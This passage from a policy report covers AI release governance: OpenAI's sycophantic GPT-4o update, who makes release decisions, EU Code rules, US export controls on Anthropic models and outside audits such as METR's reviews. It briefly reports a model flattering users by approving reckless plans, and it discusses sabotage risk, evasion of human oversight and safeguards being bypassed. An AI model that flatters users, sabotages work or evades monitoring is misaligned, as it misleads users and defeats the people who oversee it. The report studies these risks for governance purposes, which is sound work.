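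OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a principle against sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and its A/B tests count the same kind of rating. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get them in a test, whether or not its advice is good.

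Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts. OpenAI largely agreed and changed its rules. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and would act on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It did not say whose impression is enough to block a launch, or how strong that impression must be.

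The experts' judgement had limits too. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and they never explicitly flagged sycophancy. If vague unease could block any release indefinitely, a company would release very little or stop asking its testers. A company does better to treat a doubt as a sign that its tests have missed something, as the chatbot's provider did when it turned one tester's worry about heating into 200 conversations. OpenAI could have spent a week writing conversations in which users describe a reckless plan, such as stopping their medication, and counted how often the old and new versions approved. The testers' unease was the only reason to run such a test, and the results were needed to show how serious the problem was.

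### The final say at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has a more formal procedure for severe risks such as cyberattacks. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews both and assesses the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

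The group's leaders serve one-year terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a temporary chair may find it harder to oppose a launch the chief executive wants. The group also depends on the staff who write its reports. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other teams, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

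For the EU, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee systemic risk. They could object to a European release, but a parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying it out, took the final decision together. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect a majority of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. The trust therefore doesn't have to rely on management's account of a model, but none of these new powers lets it stop a release directly.

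At both companies, the executives responsible for revenue have made the final release decision. They are well placed to judge what a delay would cost, but they also have the most to gain from a launch. The chatbot's provider limits this conflict of interest by letting the head of customer safety refuse a release, though the managing director could still dismiss anyone who refused too often.

### Roles under the EU Code

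In Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice, signatories agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A provider that fills them as follows counts as meeting the main requirement, but it may propose another arrangement.

| Role | Task | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
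| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and assess risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

Under this arrangement, the people who create a risk are responsible for managing it, and someone else checks them. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing time, for example, a chief risk officer can't repeat a test that looks wrong.

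The Code doesn't specify which of these people decides whether to release a model, or whether the chief risk officer can veto the decision. A company could fill all four roles and still let its chief executive release a model over everyone's objections, as long as the company had judged the risk acceptable.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework identifies the board that oversees risk for the EU, but its section on responsibilities does not name an executive for the other roles. It refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details.

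### What the provider must put in writing

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires it to include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the provider decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision

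The conditions under which the justification would fail are valuable because the provider has to write them before it knows whether they will be inconvenient. "If the risks change materially" would be too vague to be useful. A better entry might be: "We assume that the model cannot work for more than eight hours without human help. If a customer or researcher shows that it can, this justification fails." Anyone at the AI Office could then tell whether the condition had been met.

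An informative account of the decision identifies who recommended what, who disagreed and why the decision-maker was not persuaded. The AI Office would learn almost nothing from "Leadership approved the release after careful review." If OpenAI had written an informative account of the GPT-4o update, it would have had to explain why it gave users' ratings more weight than its own testers' doubts.

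The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days later, but must still promptly send an interim version with the justification for the release and the account of the decision. The Office could therefore read the reasons for a release three weeks before it sees the full test results. Providers must also keep track of their key decisions, and must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

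### Exceptions

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may not proceed with a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. It can depart from less important steps in its framework, but at least once every 12 months it must assess whether it followed the framework and record any departures and the reasons for them. The Code doesn't specify who may approve a departure or how long it may last.

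Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the safeguards a model needed were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. The company promised to act "promptly", but a fixed expiry date would have been easier to check.

Anthropic has also disclosed departures from its policy after the fact. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic was more candid than most companies have been, but outsiders learned of the shortfalls only when it revised the policy.

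Changing a release rule can make an exception to it unnecessary. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. The company published the change, but readers couldn't tell whether the old wording would have delayed the release.

The chatbot's provider could adopt a stricter rule:

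Only the managing director may grant an exception, and only if the head of customer safety agrees in writing. The exception lists the missed requirement, the reason and the temporary protection. It expires after 30 days, and the managing director may renew it once. The provider tells the energy companies about it before the release. Nobody may grant an exception to the requirement on suicide disclosures.

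### When a competitor releases first

OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to AINews's summary of the clause, OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

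Google uses similar reasoning when it compares its own models with rivals' less protected ones. OpenAI's promise to stay above the industry norm limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but if the norm falls, it can relax them further.

Suppose the main developers block 99% of dangerous requests, and a new competitor releases a model that blocks only 80%. OpenAI could cut its figure to 90% and still be more protective than the newcomer. Other developers could then cite both companies to justify cutting theirs.

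A safer clause would let the company relax only its safeguards against the specific help that the competitor's model already gives, and would require the company to restore them once the competitor fixed or withdrew that model. A signatory of the EU Code would also have to show the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### What reopens a decision

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include:

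- one of the conditions that the provider listed has occurred
- the model has changed through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people use the model in a materially different way
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- researchers have found better tests, or reasons to distrust the old ones

Because "similar" models count, the attack on Hugging Face could have obliged other developers to reopen decisions about their own models.

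If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before customers get the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". These rules cover only systemic risks, so an update like the one to GPT-4o might not trigger them, even though millions of people use the product. A provider therefore needs its own rule for ordinary updates.

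For its most capable models, a provider must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe. OpenAI promises slightly less in its governance framework. It will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption doesn't include the word "materially", so a small improvement could require a report under the Code but not under OpenAI's framework.

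Serious incidents have shorter deadlines:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

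The deadline runs from when the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so a provider with poor monitoring may learn of an incident months later and still meet it. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and how the provider is responding. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

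Filing a report doesn't by itself suspend the release. That depends on whether the provider still judges the risk acceptable.

### Internal use before any release gate

A model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. Because the Code requires only lighter tests during development, staff could use a model for months before a full review. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

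After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on internal work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 7 August it determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.

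This rule has a time limit and a safe default, which many rules for public releases lack. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it requires adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company adopted the rule only after an attack on an outside organisation, and can drop it without anyone else's approval. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reporting and greater visibility into internal use.

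### Pre-release review by the US government

The US federal government has begun to influence when companies release their models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

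Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The company had to deny access to all foreign nationals, even those in the United States. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the government give different reasons for the export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness"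 in dealing with the vulnerabilities. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, discusses the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

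OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more slowly than planned. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

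Critics on both the left and the right call this a licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes involuntary preapproval. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says the government had still not published its framework by 13 October.

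The government formally describes the programme as voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country ahead in AI. The government has a legal basis for calling the programme voluntary, because the order doesn't penalise developers that decline to take part. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from Congress. But the critics are right about the commercial pressure. After Anthropic lost its newest products for 19 days, few developers would refuse an official request to wait.

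Some critics accept that the government may need to intervene. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but the lack of criteria makes it impossible to tell. If Anthropic's account is complete, a published threshold based on what a model adds to existing tools might have kept Fable 5 available. If officials had other evidence, outsiders can't judge it. Anthropic has proposed scoring ways around a model's safeguards by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find, but it hasn't proposed a score at which a government should step in.

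De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Each review would end in one of a fixed list of outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. If the review passed its deadline, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

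This default is the opposite of the chatbot provider's rule, which counts a missing result as a failure. The difference is reasonable because a provider controls its own evidence, whereas a government that restricts someone else's product should have to explain why. A deadline could still expire before officials finish testing a dangerous model, so the proposal depends on officials having a legal power they can use quickly.

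EU officials may learn more about these reviews than the American public does. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU Code, so they must state in their reports to the AI Office whether outside parties influenced a release decision. They can leave out only what national security law requires them to withhold.

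## Independent checks on the release decision

A release record is only as reliable as the company that wrote it, unless an outsider can check it. The outsider can test the model, audit whether the company followed its own framework, or judge whether that framework is strict enough, and each check needs different evidence.

| Check | What the outsider needs | An opinion the evidence could support |
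|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The release version, a version without safeguards, computing power and time | "In four weeks, our ten experts could not get the model to write a working attack" |
| Auditing compliance | The framework, the dated criteria, all test records, the exceptions and interviews with staff | "The company followed its release procedure, apart from two departures listed here" |
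| Judging adequacy | All of the above, and an outside standard to compare the framework with | "The company's limit on cyber risk is too lenient for a public release" |

A provider can pass one check and fail another. An outside clinic might run the suicide test on the energy chatbot and find no failures, while an auditor discovers that the managing director granted an exception without the required signature. A health authority might then find the paperwork in order but object to a limit of 1 in 1,000.

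Gallagher objects to auditing Anthropic against its compliance framework because a compliance audit can make a company with weak rules look good. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would address this by having the US government set minimum standards for every framework. Private auditors might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether the frameworks are adequate, because that judgement also affects what the next standards should require.

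### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The European Commission's Code of Practice normally requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to testing it themselves.

An evaluator is independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. The Code gives no figure for financial dependence. An evaluator that gets 1% of its income from OpenAI clearly qualifies and one that gets 80% clearly doesn't, but assessors could disagree about 25%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other industries typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. It adds that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

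A provider whose model does not qualify for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption may go without outside evaluators only if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The search could be, for example, a public call open for 20 working days. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why the exception applies. A provider that offered poor terms might attract no applicants, so the Office should ask to see the offer as well as the list of applicants.

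Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. As with the provider's own tests, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the test.

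After release, the provider must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and certain other rules. That procedure can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk. This limit only covers research after release, so evaluators who test a model before release should write a similar limit into their contracts.

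The Code relies much less on outsiders to judge whether a provider's framework is adequate and whether the provider has followed it. The provider makes both judgments itself in a yearly assessment, and no outside auditor has to check them.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

The American state laws put more weight on compliance, and only Illinois requires an outsider to check it.

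| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must say about outside assessors | How the developer "approaches" using them | "In detail", how the developer "handles" using them | How the developer "approaches" using them |
| Outside test before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |

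New York's wording, in the amended text published by the New York State Senate, is slightly stricter than California's. A developer that wrote only that it consults experts when useful would struggle to call that statement a detailed description. But it could still comply by explaining at length that it rarely uses outsiders.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adopted in July 2026, requires a large developer to hire an auditor that has employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for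 a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

An audit like this could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about what OpenAI had meant by one clause of its framework. The public had only OpenAI's account of this. An auditor could have looked for drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the clause, then given a signed opinion on whether the company had followed it.

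But the Illinois audit has gaps. It happens once a year, regardless of when models are released, so a developer could launch a model in February and hear the auditor's objections in December. It covers the act's section on frameworks and transparency but not its section on reporting incidents. The developer also writes the framework, so the auditor checks the company against what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls "their own standards".

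State officials may also see less than the auditor. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days and sends the state the same version. No state body has an explicit right to the full text, according to DLA Piper (2026). But legislators exempted unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

### Four levels of assurance

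A company can call itself "audited" after three weeks of outside tests or after years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these cases.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
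| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Unredacted safety cases, decision records, staff interviews, samples of logs | Carelessness, selective reporting of results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Every model, process and decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
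| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Some contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for such audits. But the scale helps buyers recognise a shallow audit, and not every auditor benefits from that.

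The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including two from February 2026 that covered Claude Opus 4.6. In one, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material that Anthropic shared for it and non-public information from an earlier review. METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

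That is an opinion about Anthropic's argument. The risk may still have been very low, but Anthropic had not shown it. METR was more positive about the separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clearly represented but called for more analysis in places.

Both METR reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic launched the model in early February, and METR published its first review of the sabotage report on 12 March and its review of the research section on 8 May. The reviews could influence only later decisions, such as whether to restrict the model or how to assess the next one.

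On the scale above, the reviews probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR saw the kind of internal material that belongs to AAL-2, including an unredacted copy of the sabotage report, but it mainly assessed Anthropic's own arguments. At AAL-2, an auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the model it examined was the one on sale.

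A later correction shows why the scope of a review matters. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that the February report had not considered its human feedback platforms, where contractors had used models with the bioweapon filters switched off. It raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR was reviewing the research section, so it had no reason to cover those platforms. Brundage and colleagues warn against taking an auditor's correct finding about one system to describe the whole company.

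METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. All four companies took part voluntarily and could decline next time. The commentator thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

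### What makes a release record auditable

An auditor often arrives months after the decision, so the provider has to keep the evidence in a form it can't easily change. For example, an auditor might examine the energy chatbot's record of 16 March.

**Dated criteria.** According to the record, the head of customer safety fixed the pass marks on 2 February. Anyone can backdate a document, so the provider should send the auditor a copy that day. Scientists similarly use preregistration to show that they chose a hypothesis before seeing the data.

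The provider can compute a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the tested version and the version on sale have different fingerprints, the test result may not apply to the version on sale. The provider should also record the chatbot's standing instructions, filters and tools, because changing any of these can alter its behaviour even if the model file stays the same.

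**Retained transcripts.** To verify the result, an auditor needs to regrade all 2,995 conversations, which would take one person about 150 hours. Auditors in other fields usually check a sample, but sampling works badly for a test that allows no failures. If the graders wrongly passed one conversation, an auditor who regraded 300 at random would have only a 10% chance of seeing it.

The EU Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show the AI Office what the test looked like, but far too few to find rare mistakes. The Office can ask for more, so the provider should keep all the inputs and outputs.

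**Logged exceptions.** An empty log might mean that nobody broke a rule or that nobody recorded the exceptions, so the auditor should ask staff privately whether they remember any.

The auditor could work from these questions:

- Did someone outside the company hold the criteria before the first test began?
- Do the fingerprint and settings of the tested version match those of the version on sale?
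- Do the computing logs show any test runs that are missing from the file?
- Does regrading the transcripts give the same result?
- Did every exception have the right approval, and did it end on time?
- Who objected to the release, and what answer did they get?
- Has anything happened since then that should have reopened the decision?

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The best evidence that this matters, and that a government can fix it, comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of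 the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most. An AI auditor's opinion about a safety framework is also harder to recheck than a smoke reading.

ARI proposes similar rules for AI. The regulator would run a fund that collects fees from developers and pays the auditors. It would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer, rotate auditors periodically and restrict moves between auditing firms and the companies they examine. Illinois bans financial interests and fees that depend on results, but it lets developers choose their auditors and has no revenue cap or rotation rule.

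Share ownership creates another conflict of interest, because many experts on frontier AI own stock in the companies where they trained. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares. That is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, though the only person on the team who understands a crucial test may be someone who owns shares.

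### Too few auditors and too little time

Hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. If a legislature made audits compulsory tomorrow, firms that understand paperwork but not models could rush into the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for subjects such as biological weapons and take responsibility for the whole report.

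ARI would introduce private auditors in three phases. At first, government examiners would conduct all the examinations. Once the regulator certified that enough qualified firms existed for a given risk, the government and a firm chosen by the developer would each examine that risk. In the last phase, two firms would examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between the two findings would prompt a review, so a stricter auditor could expose a lenient one.

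Qualified testers also need enough time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. Even the EU Code's 20 working days could therefore be too short. Testers could start earlier on an unfinished version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. ARI would go further by having a standing team examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks.

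A testing deadline can protect a developer from endless delay, but it also determines whether a model can be released before testing is finished. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before the release of the most capable models. Under this proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. A single extension of, say, 15 working days, with written reasons, would give the testers more time without letting them delay a release indefinitely. Anthropic's proposal, eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

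### Secrecy

Developers have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker. But they can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. In Illinois, a developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. These restrictions are reasonable for a bioweapons test, but they would make it hard to check a long calculation.

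An outsider who sees the unredacted report can tell the public whether the redactions matter. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its first sabotage risk report, and METR (2025) commented publicly on the redactions. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator and that the law name someone to settle disputes over what they may remove. If refusing access had no consequences, a company could get a better report by showing the auditor less. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

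### Whether a government body should do the work

Khan argues that who does the audits should depend on the number of developers. Private assessors are useful when there are too many companies for officials to audit, but the United States has only about five frontier labs. Government assessors might therefore start sooner. They also wouldn't depend on fees from the companies and could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues report that government tests by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have already found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

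Brundage and colleagues nevertheless favour private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed. Khan acknowledges that even special hiring powers would not close the pay gap with industry. Government examiners would be independent of the developer but not of politicians, and this year's federal restrictions on releases have made that concern more pressing. ARI's blueprint has one protection against political interference, which is that an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

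Congress has considered versions of both checks but has passed neither. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would require an annual independent compliance audit and set minimum requirements for frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Under an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, licensed private organisations would verify compliance and "ensure the adequacy" of each framework, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better on this point, because a private firm that decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable is making a public decision without public accountability.

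Thousands of companies sell ordinary products such as chatbots, too many for any government to station examiners at each one. Private auditors could check the energy chatbot's records instead. A regulator would assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck a random share of their work.
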